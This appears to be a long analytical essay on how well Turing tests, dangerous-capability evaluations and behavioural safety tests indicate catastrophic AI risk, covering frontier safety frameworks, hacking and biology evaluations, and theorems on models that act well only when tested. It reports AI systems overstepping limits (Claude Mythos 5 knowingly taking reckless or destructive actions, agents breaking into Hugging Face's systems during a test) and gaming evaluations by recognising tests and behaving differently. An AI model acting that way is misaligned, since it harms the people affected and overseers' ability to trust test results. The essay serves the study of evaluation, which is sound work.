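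Some critics objected to the removal. Shyam Krishna, an AI policy researcher, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI "appears to be shifting its approach". The reasoning about slow harms also has a gap, because slow harms can still be irreversible. If a manipulated election brought in a government that then abolished elections, voters could not vote it out.

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own. The current version, 3.1, came out in April 2026 (*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*). A model reaches the critical level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough that it could reasonably lead to severe harm. DeepMind marks this level as exploratory because research on the subject is new.

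It also recommends fairly light protection against theft for such a model, because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. It recommends much stronger security for a model that can automate AI research. DeepMind's reasons for light protection are similar to OpenAI's probable reasons for exclusion, so the two companies may agree about the facts more than their lists suggest.

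The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The description of manipulation is the closest of the four to the Turing test, because it singles out long conversations and cases where people can't reasonably detect that they are being influenced. The AI Act counts serious damage to fundamental rights or to society as a whole as systemic, so a rigged election qualifies even if nobody dies.

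OpenAI also has to address the code. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to explain how the company meets such legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026), therefore includes the risk that the company's own framework leaves out.

| Policy | Harm that counts | Treatment of manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Not tracked |
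| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (April 2026) | Harm "at severe scale" | One critical level, marked exploratory |
| EU code of practice (July 2025) | Includes damage to rights and to society as a whole | One of four named risks |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Includes over 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident | Named, but with no risk levels |

OpenAI's two policies differ mostly in their bar for harm, and the higher bar may not be final. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework after its Astra model came close to a critical level of hacking ability. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's 1 September announcement that the model had reached that level, still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework.

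In the newer policy, OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may be a better answer to manipulation than testing models beforehand. Monitoring can cover thousands of accounts, which makes an influence campaign easier to recognise than it would be from one conversation in a laboratory. But it only works if the developer can see the conversations. LLaMa-3.1-405B also passed the three-party test, and since 2024 anyone with enough hardware has been able to download it and run it without Meta being able to monitor its use.

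## Do tests of dangerous abilities say more about catastrophic risk?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping to make a weapon or breaking into well-protected computers. It is better evidence about catastrophic risk than a Turing test, because the tasks resemble parts of a real attack and a model can't succeed just by seeming human. But doing well on these tasks is still far from causing a catastrophe, and it has become harder to trust that a model with a low score lacks the ability.

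### Working backwards from the harm

Designers of these tests start with the harm and work backwards:

1. They write down a path to it, including who the attacker is and what that person would have to do.
2. They look for the hardest steps, which stop most would-be attackers today.
3. They choose tasks to stand in for those steps, because letting a model carry out the attack itself would be illegal or unsafe.
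4. They set a threshold, a level of ability at which the developer must add safeguards.

A mistake at the second step can make the test useless. If attackers can already buy the equipment but don't know how to use it, a model that finds cheaper equipment adds almost nothing to the danger.

The hardest step also depends on the attacker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the safety report published with those models, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity, in Anthropic's view, limits the development of new weapons. Testing for CB-1 requires tasks that beginners can't do, but testing for CB-2 requires tasks that most professionals can't do either.

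### How OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability shows how a developer uses results on test tasks to make a decision. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and work out how to exploit them, without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

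OpenAI ran Astra on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but it might have seen those flaws in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious, recently published flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on these than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks, and OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical.

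The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, but the evidence OpenAI described comes from a few, so the company had to generalise, and it erred on the side of caution. Before it finished testing, it had already warned the public that it could not rule out critical abilities.

The rating triggered safeguards but did not stop Astra's release. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release, limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and added monitoring that can stop it mid-task. It also trained Astra to refuse more often. In tests designed to get round its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September, two days after the company made the rating public.

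OpenAI wrote the threshold, chose the tests and judged its own safeguards sufficient, so outside checks are valuable. One such check came from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which builds simulated company networks for models to attack. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder network, with stronger security and no planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

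Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. However, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the model's safeguards, which is the right choice for measuring what a model can do but makes the result a poor guide to what someone could do with the public version.

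### Why a failure proves less than a success

A model that breaks into a network during a test has that ability, but one that fails may either lack it or have had poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. GPT-4.5, for example, lost most of its Turing-test games until researchers gave it a persona.

Chance also makes failures harder to interpret. Twelve successes in twelve runs show with 95% confidence that a model's true success rate is above 78%, but twelve failures show only that it is below 22%, which could still be high enough to be dangerous. A model that succeeds 3% of the time will usually fail all twelve runs, yet an attacker who spends $5,000 on a hundred independent attempts, at $50 each, has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

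Real attempts aren't fully independent. A model may get stuck at the same point every time, and a failed break-in may alert the defenders. But the number of attempts matters enough that Ulurmak and Kurban want researchers to set it in advance and report it with the result.

Developers make some tests of dangerous abilities easier than the real task. If a model fails even with its safeguards removed and plenty of help, it probably can't do the real task either. These tests are useful only while models keep failing them, because a pass removes that reassurance but doesn't show whether the model can do the real task.

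### What happens when the easy tests run out

A developer can then look for harder tests, turn to human experts, or add safeguards as if the model had the ability. Anthropic has done all three to some extent for biological weapons. In June, it judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, it came to the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty".

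Anthropic therefore releases each of these models in two forms. Fable has strong biological and cybersecurity safeguards and is available to everyone. Mythos is the same model with looser safeguards, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says organisations must apply for access to it. This makes the exact position of the CB-2 threshold less important, because the public version has safeguards even though Anthropic thinks the model falls below the threshold.

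Automated tests now count for less in the CB-2 decision than studies with people. MCNAIR, which published an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, points out this reliance on human studies. The newest automated CB-2 test it knew of, on designing RNA sequences, was from May. Studies with experts are slow and expensive, which is a problem when a developer releases a new model every couple of months.

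In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results of one such study from November. Teams worked with Mythos 5.2 on a scenario about either rare earths or bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5.

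Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 often cited papers that were only superficially relevant and mistook small variations on existing work for new ideas. The model apparently helped experts produce plans much faster, but not plans that would work. The time savings are estimates, because the quoted results include no comparison with teams working without the model.

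Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not reached CB-2, but objected that Anthropic had not made clear what score would have changed its mind. He also doubted that this method would reveal a dangerous model in advance. The first objection is serious because Katja Grace's idea of building an alarm depends on agreeing on a score beforehand. Without one, a developer can explain away each small rise. Developers can also change the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes to its policy.

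Developers do not always treat an unclear result as a reason for caution. In a test of online influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and its targets were simulated people. Both criticisms are reasonable, but they also applied to the test before the model scored well.

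### Do models help novices in the laboratory?

The most direct way to measure how much a model helps people is to give it to one group and withhold it from another. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial that did this in the summer of 2025. In the trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. One group could use language models, and the other had only the internet.

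In the group with language models, 5.2% of people completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. That is roughly four people against five, so the models made no detectable difference. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers combined the tasks and estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

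This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists. It is weaker evidence that they gave no help at all, because almost everyone failed the full series, and a test that hard can hide a real improvement, just as the early Turing tests could. The range also includes both a slight hindrance and more than a doubling of success. The models are now well over a year old, so the trial can't establish how much Mythos 5.2 would help a novice.

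The trial also showed a gap between written tests and practical work, since language models were already doing well on biology benchmarks. The February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a review by an international panel of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, similarly found that AI tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. It also noted that several developers had added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons.

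### Why a valid score is not a risk estimate

Suppose a test measured perfectly how much a model helps an attacker. The danger would still depend on how many people want to attack, whether they can get the model's help, how well their targets are defended, and how much damage one success does. In a simple form,

extra harm per year = attackers × share who get help × (success rate with the model − success rate without it) × harm per success

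A dangerous-capability evaluation mostly measures how much a model raises an attacker's chance of success. Suppose that ten groups try an attack each year, half of them get the model's help, and that help raises their chance of success from 1% to 3%. The model then causes one extra successful attack per decade on average. If better safeguards cut the share of groups that get help from a half to a twentieth, it causes one per century, though its score on the evaluation is the same. Whether one per century is tolerable depends on the harm each attack does, which could range from emptying a company's bank account to starting a pandemic.

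Safety benchmarks rarely measure these other terms. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks, covering everyday harms such as bias and abuse as well as dangerous abilities. Of these, 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. Only 36 distinguished more severe harms from less severe ones, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their grades. Most (81%) tested only for known risks.

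Engineers who assess the safety of a power station or an aircraft estimate both how likely a failure is and how bad it would be. Yu and colleagues suggest a first step towards the likelihood part:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that type

They illustrate it with Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model, and a collection of real chatbot conversations. The last column of the table applies their formula and gives the result per million requests. (For the last two rows, the paper itself prints the equivalent of 11,500 and 1,200, which do not follow from the formula.)

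| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Answered, per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,010 |

The refusal rates all look fairly high, but the model would answer about 800 times as many sexual requests as requests about self-harm. The formula still leaves out severity, and one answer about self-harm may do more damage than many answers to sexual requests.

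A sample of ordinary chats is even less suited to catastrophes. Someone planning a biological attack may appear once in billions of conversations, or never, so the sample can't show how common such people are. Estimates of their number have to come from other evidence, such as intelligence work and the history of terrorism, and are likely to remain very uncertain.

### Is capability the same as power?

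In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think people who fear AI often confuse capability with power. They define power as the ability to change one's surroundings, which depends on much more than intelligence. A model that can plan an attack has little power until someone gives it access to money, machines or other people's computers. Governments and companies can limit that access however clever the model becomes.

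They also think that most defences against misuse belong outside the model. A model can't distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a swindler's, but an email filter or a bank may catch the fraud later. In cybersecurity, defenders can use the same tools as attackers to find flaws and fix them first.

Their distinction is sound, and it explains why twelve successful attacks on a simulated network do not imply twelve real thefts. But capability can also create access, because the barriers that contain an AI are partly software, which an AI that is very good at hacking is good at breaking. OpenAI describes an incident in which AI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face.

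Another objection is that defences may exist but arrive too late. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned in November of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports his reasoning that AI lets attackers exploit, at enormous scale, flaws that organisations have tolerated for years. Horne also gave the optimists some evidence, saying that AI is helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever and that the makers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month.

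But a fix protects only those who install it. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. A hospital with ten-year-old machines may need years to replace them, while the simulated networks used in tests went from weakly defended ones to Zero Energy in less than eight months. The delay could be worse in biology, because developing a vaccine and giving it to billions of people takes much longer than updating a browser. So the disagreement is largely about whether protection can spread quickly enough, and the answer may differ from one danger to another.

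### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

Recent attacks let us compare the tests with actual harm. On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers combined hacking software, originally designed to test a client's defences, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. But the NCSC added that the attackers exploited nothing "new or novel", and that their software gave a typical attacker no new capability.

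The autumn's attackers used known weaknesses against organisations that had neglected basic security. They would not have needed a model close to OpenAI's Critical threshold, which concerns unknown flaws and new strategies against well-protected targets. In the formula above, AI seems mainly to have raised the number of attacks, which tests like ExploitBench don't measure.

Narayanan and Kapoor can point out that ordinary precautions would have stopped much of this, and that nothing close to a catastrophe followed. Those who expect defences to lag can reply that the precautions were well known and many organisations still hadn't taken them. Both are right about these attacks, but we can't infer much from either point about an attack using unknown flaws, because even a well-run organisation would be vulnerable to it.

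The lack of novel attacks is only modest evidence that Astra's hacking ability is harmless. OpenAI's restrictions may have kept that ability from criminals. Investigators are also more likely to recognise a familiar attack than a new one. And criminals who rely on cheap open models are using systems some months behind the best. If open models reach Astra's level, restricting access to Astra will no longer keep that ability from them. In December, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of the leading models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations", including those that have not yet faced an AI-assisted attack.

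## Can good behaviour in tests show that a system is safe?

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a system could do harm, not whether it would. To find out whether it would, developers mostly test how it behaves, checking for example whether it refuses harmful requests, follows its instructions and avoids tampering with its safeguards. They hope that good behaviour in enough tests shows that the system is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues the aims they intended.

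### If a machine behaves exactly like a person

*Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a machine that passes a strong enough Turing test must be as safe as the person it imitates, because it would do whatever that person would do.

The test in *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI* is far stricter than Jones and Bergen's. It requires that for every person there is a machine whose output no detector can tell from that person's. A detector can combine people and computers and use up to 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 10^35 in the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the post. It compares many copies of the person with many copies of the machine over about a year, including times when they are sleepy, distracted or slightly drunk.

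The post then describes replacing the US president with such a machine. If this changed the world's prospects, the change would reveal that the president was a machine, and it would fail the test. So a machine that passes must leave those prospects unchanged. The same reasoning applies to each further official replaced, until machines hold every position of power. The post classes the result as friendly AI because the world would fare exactly as well or as badly as under human government.

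*Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (2018) describes an older version of the idea, the Moral Turing Test. Moral behaviour is part of behaviour, so a machine whose behaviour is always indistinguishable from a human's must also match a human's moral behaviour.

The replacement argument works if the machines match the people exactly. If they are only similar enough that a detector can't tell them from the people, small differences can add up. If each replacement raises the chance of a disaster by one in a billion, which is far too little to detect, a hundred million replacements could raise it by ten percentage points. A commenter on the post made a related point about sandpiles, which look stable as grains are added one by one until the pile collapses.

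### The bank teller

Nobody can check that a machine would match a person in every situation, including when no one is watching. In the discussion of *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI*, a defender of the argument replies that the criterion is mathematical, like the centre of mass of a building, which exists whether or not anyone measures it. This is a legitimate way to define a property, but it doesn't help someone deciding whether to put a particular machine in charge of anything, because a finite test covers only some situations.

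One commenter compared the problem to hiring a bank teller. Suppose someone passes the bank's test of trustworthiness, gets the job and then steals everything within reach. It would be odd to say that the thief had failed the test, since the test is meant to identify thieves before they are hired. Now suppose the bank advertises both at a local college and on a private forum for con artists. The test becomes almost useless, because the con artists will behave like the students until they are hired. The bank would do better to avoid attracting them.

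One view is that a very capable AI with hidden aims would pass behavioural safety tests, much as a chatbot built for the Turing test can pass it without much intelligence. If so, the AI's makers would learn more about its safety from how they produced it than from its test score.

The defender's answer is to pick the smallest model that imitates the person, because hidden aims would need extra machinery that the smallest model wouldn't have. This argument has some support, since training does tend to favour simple patterns over elaborate ones. But nobody knows how to find the smallest such model, or how to confirm that a given model is the smallest. People also behave better when someone is watching, and the defender concedes that people hide their aims "all the time". Even the smallest faithful imitator of such a person would have to do the same.

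### What the theorem proves

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives a mathematical version of the commenter's objection, proving that under certain assumptions no behavioural test can distinguish an aligned model from one that is aligned only during tests.

In the paper's notation, θ is a full description of how a model would behave in every situation. The probability that the model takes action *a* after a conversation *h* is π_θ(*a* | *h*, *z*), where *z* is any clue about whether it is in a test. The theorem assumes that:

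1. the evaluators see only a finite set of conversations, H_E;
2. models can make their behaviour depend on *z*;
3. there are two different models, θ and θ′, that behave identically on everything in H_E but differently elsewhere.

It follows that

P_θ(*D*) = P_θ′(*D*) for every possible set of test results *D*

so no rule for judging the results can do better than chance at telling θ from θ′. The proof is short. The probability of a whole conversation is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's messages and of the model's replies. On the tested conversations, both models give each reply the same probability, so the products are equal too. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help.

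The conclusion follows almost directly from the third assumption, that two such models exist. The theorem doesn't show how often training produces the unsafe one. Santos-Grueiro claims only that a pass narrows the possibilities to a set of models, some of which may be unsafe outside the test. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that training often produces unsafe models, that well-behaved models are deceptive, or that testing is useless.

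A simulation in the paper shows how much a program's failure rate can differ between testing and use. The program has to cross a grid without falling into lava. Guardrails always surround the bridge in tests, but only half the time in use. One version of the program avoids lava regardless, while a second takes a risky shortcut whenever it detects few guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs, the first version failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48%.

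Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to give one label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced real use. After about 1,500 examples, the model chose correctly every time on new requests. Santos-Grueiro offers this as a reply to people who expect training to remove such conditional behaviour because it is complicated. The result shows that a model can learn the behaviour easily, but it is little evidence that ordinary training would produce it by accident, because this training specifically rewarded it. The behaviour was also fragile, as the model gave the right label only 16% of the time when the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning.

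### When a test reveals that it is a test

The clue *z* need not be an announcement. In a companion paper, Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, treats a test as a channel that can leak information to the model. Tests and real use differ in wording, formatting and the tools available, and any such difference could show a model which one it is in. The paper proves a limit on how much this can matter:

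|risk in tests − risk in use| ≤ *B* × √(2 × *I*)

Here *B* is the greatest harm one act can do, on whatever scale the evaluators choose, and *I* is the amount of information the conversation contains about whether it is a test. If *I* is zero, the model cannot tell a test from real use, so it must behave equally well in both.

For example, suppose that a bad act counts as 1 and anything else as 0, so that *B* is 1, and that tests and real uses are equally common. If the clues let a model guess correctly 60% of the time, *I* is about 0.02 and the gap can be at most 20 percentage points. A model would reach that limit by misbehaving whenever it guessed that it was in real use, which would happen in 40% of tests and 60% of real uses. If it can guess correctly 90% of the time, the limit rises to 86 points, close to the maximum possible gap of 100.

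Current models recognise many tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that all 12 language models they studied could tell records of tests from records of real use at rates well above chance, and that the newest of each company's models did best.

Models sometimes behave better when they recognise a test, but not always. In *SayDo* (2026), a set of simulated robot-control tasks, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, compared with 39% of the others. But *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found the opposite at OpenAI, where all six models studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in safety tests than in similar real work. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference.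 Telling it what the test was for substantially improved its results, and giving it a false purpose made them substantially worse.

A test can make a model look safer or less safe than it is, so evaluators can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount. They can make tests more like real use, or try to make models less sensitive to the difference between the two. Santos-Grueiro tried the second approach on two open models with deliberately planted faults, such as agreeing that the Earth is flat when the user seems to believe it. The method penalised a model whenever a small detector could identify the setting, test or real use, from the model's internal state. This could suppress the faults without making the models measurably less useful. But some faults disappeared while the detector could still identify the setting, and some came back when the penalty increased, so the method offers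 no guarantee.

### Ten thousand clean trials

Even if a model can't recognise a test, testing has an ordinary statistical limit. Suppose that evaluators run 10,000 independent trials and see no bad act. If the true rate of bad acts is *p* per use, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)^10,000. The largest rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is

*p* ≈ ln(20) ÷ 10,000 ≈ 0.03%

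If a system commits no bad acts in 10,000 trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate of bad acts is about 0.03%, or 300,000 bad acts over a billion uses. The true number could be zero, and nothing in the data suggests that it is near 300,000, but the trials can't rule that out. To lower the bound to one bad act per billion uses, the evaluators would need about three billion trials without a bad act.

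Minor misconduct, such as rudeness, might be tolerable even in 300,000 cases, and the developer could fix the fault after the first few complaints. But even one act that could cause a catastrophe may be too many, and the developer may have no chance to fix anything afterwards.

The calculation also assumes that real use resembles the test. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers a self-driving car that is hardly ever tested in snow, and a customer who drives in snow on nearly every trip. Suppose one test drive in 100,000 is snowy. Then 10,000 test drives have a 90% chance of including no snow, and a car that always crashes in snow would usually finish with a perfect record.

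Srivastava proves how badly this can mislead an evaluator who draws test cases at random and sees only what the system does:

average error in the estimated risk ≥ (δ × *L* ÷ 4) × (1 − ε)^*m*

ε is the share of tests in which the dangerous condition occurs, δ is the share of real uses in which it occurs, *L* is how much more harm the system does under that condition, and *m* is the number of tests. For the customer in the snow, δ and *L* are both about 1. In the worst case, then, any estimate of the crash rate will be wrong by at least 23 percentage points on average, whatever method the evaluator uses to analyse the 10,000 drives. This can happen even if the car has no hidden aims and does not know that it is in a test.

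Evaluators can anticipate conditions such as snow and test for them. The harder cases are conditions they haven't thought of or can't safely create in a test, such as a model gaining real control of a power grid.

### Does a safety score measure one thing?

The calculations so far assume that evaluators can recognise a bad act and that their score counts the acts they care about. Published safety scores often combine very different kinds of conduct. HELM Safety, a leaderboard from Stanford, averages a model's results on five datasets, four of which seem to measure how reliably it refuses harmful requests. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (October 2026), Stewart, Botter and colleagues checked whether the scores measure a tendency to refuse such requests.

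Three of the four datasets were saturated, with average pass rates between 92 and 94%, so the researchers analysed the fourth, HarmBench, where the average was 67%. They used the results of 81 models on 398 of its requests. Half were direct requests for something harmful, a quarter were harmful requests set inside a longer scenario, and a quarter were requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

If a single tendency to refuse explains the results, a statistical model with one number for each language model, like the one behind Epoch AI's index, should predict which language models pass which tests. The researchers fitted statistical models of this kind to 80% of the results and used them to predict the rest. The best version with one number per language model gave the actual outcomes an average probability of about 72%. A version with three numbers per language model, one for each type of request,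 raised this to 77%. The gain appeared in every repetition, and a smaller one remained when the researchers left out the copyright requests.

The researchers also compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. If the score measures one tendency, two models with the same overall level should be equally likely to pass any given request, whoever made them. But on 13 requests, the likelihood of passing differed between the two companies' models even at the same overall level. When the researchers matched models separately on each type of request, only one such difference remained. This is weaker evidence than the predictions because the groups are small and the models in each are closely related.

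Stewart and colleagues think the copyright requests differ from the others because passing them depends mostly on what a model has memorised. A model can't reproduce a song it never learned, even if it doesn't refuse. Models with the same score can therefore differ in how dangerous they are. A model that fails all 100 copyright requests and passes everything else scores 75%. A model that gives harmful answers to 100 of the direct requests and passes everything else also scores 75%, but is clearly more dangerous.

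The audit has its own limits. It examined one version of one leaderboard. Two language models graded the answers, and the researchers counted only a perfect score from both as a pass. But the main finding doesn't depend on models recognising tests or hiding anything. A score can be a poor guide to a particular danger even when every answer is honest.

### What tests of conduct still achieve

Tests are most valuable when they reveal a dangerous ability or bad conduct. Success in a test of dangerous abilities proves more than failure does. In a test of conduct, one clear bad act proves more than a good one, because it shows that a system can't be relied on never to do such a thing, whereas a well-disguised unsafe system would behave well too.

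Behavioural tests do find problems. In its report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. Ten thousand trials will almost certainly expose any fault that occurs in more than one use in a thousand, if the trials resemble real use. Most everyday faults are this frequent, and developers can fix them before release and rerun the trials to check the repairs.

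Good results are more informative when evaluators have reason to think the model couldn't recognise the test, or would have behaved the same way if it had. Without such a reason, developers sometimes discount their own results. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic explaining that it chose not to publish full results from a set of extreme scenarios because Claude Haiku 4.5 had often recognised them as tests, and the company didn't trust the model's behaviour there to be representative.

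### Looking inside the model

The theorem applies to evaluators who see only a model's behaviour. If they can also record its internal activity, two models that act alike may still look different, because only one is checking whether it is in a test. Santos-Grueiro therefore recommends adding internal evidence to behavioural tests, but does not claim that current methods can guarantee safety.

Evidence about a model's internal activity can already distinguish cases that look the same from outside. Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. The actions alone didn't show whether the model had misunderstood its limits or knowingly overstepped them. Anthropic examined its internal activity and found signs that it was aware of breaking the rules at the time. This matters because explaining the rules more clearly might correct a misunderstanding, but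 probably wouldn't stop a model from knowingly breaking them.

Evidence from inside a model can be ambiguous too. Anthropic had an investigator review records of its behavioural tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, using tools that read the model's internal activity. In 43% of the records, the readings linked an awareness of being in a test to a specific choice the model made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But as cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company gave little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without such an estimate, readers can't tell how far to adjust the test results.

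Researchers could estimate the effect of test awareness by altering a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes work in which Hua and colleagues did this to weaken a model's response to being in a test, and its behaviour moved closer to what it did in real use. The paper also cites a warning that a detector of test awareness may be responding to the format of the prompt instead. Such a detector would work well on familiar tests and fail on new ones, which is the problem evaluators hoped to avoid by examining the model's internal activity.

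Srivastava proves that a good enough internal detector lets an evaluator estimate the risk in real use, but the evaluator in the proof can also collect samples from real use, which accounts for much of the advantage. Internal readings taken only during tests cover the same limited set of situations as the behaviour observed in them. If a model's dangerous reasoning starts only when it has a real opportunity, there may be nothing unusual to detect beforehand. Evaluators would then have to find the inactive tendency in the model's structure or keep monitoring the model after release.

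## How much should a test result change an estimate of catastrophic risk?

Behavioural tests can't settle whether an AI system is dangerous, but their results can still move an estimate up or down. Bayes' rule, the law of probability behind the earlier driving-test example, gives the size of the move:

odds after the result = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone is 5% confident that a new system could cause a catastrophe, so the odds are 5 to 95. (All figures here are invented.) The system then passes a Turing test with a persona prompt. A system that could cause a catastrophe could almost certainly hold a conversation, so it would have a 95% chance of passing. Many harmless chatbots pass too, so a system that couldn't cause a catastrophe would have an 80% chance. The pass multiplies the odds by 95/80, or about 1.2, which raises the estimate only to about 6%.

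| Result | Probability if the system could cause a catastrophe | Probability if it couldn't | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a Turing test with a persona | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 6% |
| Fails a Turing test without a persona | 50% | 60% | 0.83 | 4% |
| Does well on a hard test of dangerous abilities | 90% | 10% | 9 | 32% |

The failure in the table is weak evidence because capable models often fail without a persona. A failure with the persona would be much stronger evidence. Its probability would be 5% if the belief is true and 20% if it is false, so the belief would fall to 1.3%. When nearly every system passes a test, a failure is more informative than a pass.

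Even the result with a ratio of 9 leaves the belief below one third. Of 1,000 systems like this one, 50 could cause a catastrophe, and 45 of those would do well on the test. But so would 95 of the 950 harmless ones, so only 45 of the 140 high scorers are dangerous. A high score on a second, equally good test would raise the belief to 81% if the two tests were independent. If the second test mostly repeated the tasks of the first, it would add almost nothing.

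### Which numbers do people dispute?

People disagree most about the starting estimate. If a test result has a likelihood ratio of 9, someone who starts at 0.1% ends up at 0.9%, while someone who starts at 25% ends up at 75%. These two people could recommend opposite policies even if they agree completely about the test.

They may also disagree about the test. If dangerous systems might recognise it and deliberately do badly, the chance that a dangerous system scores high is below 90%. At 50%, the result would raise a 5% belief to 21% instead of 32%. Other critics think such tests are too easy, since a simulated network with no security team is simpler to attack than a real one. If half of harmless systems would do well, the belief rises only to about 9%. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, so these probabilities can't be looked up and have to come from arguments about what a dangerous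 system would be like.

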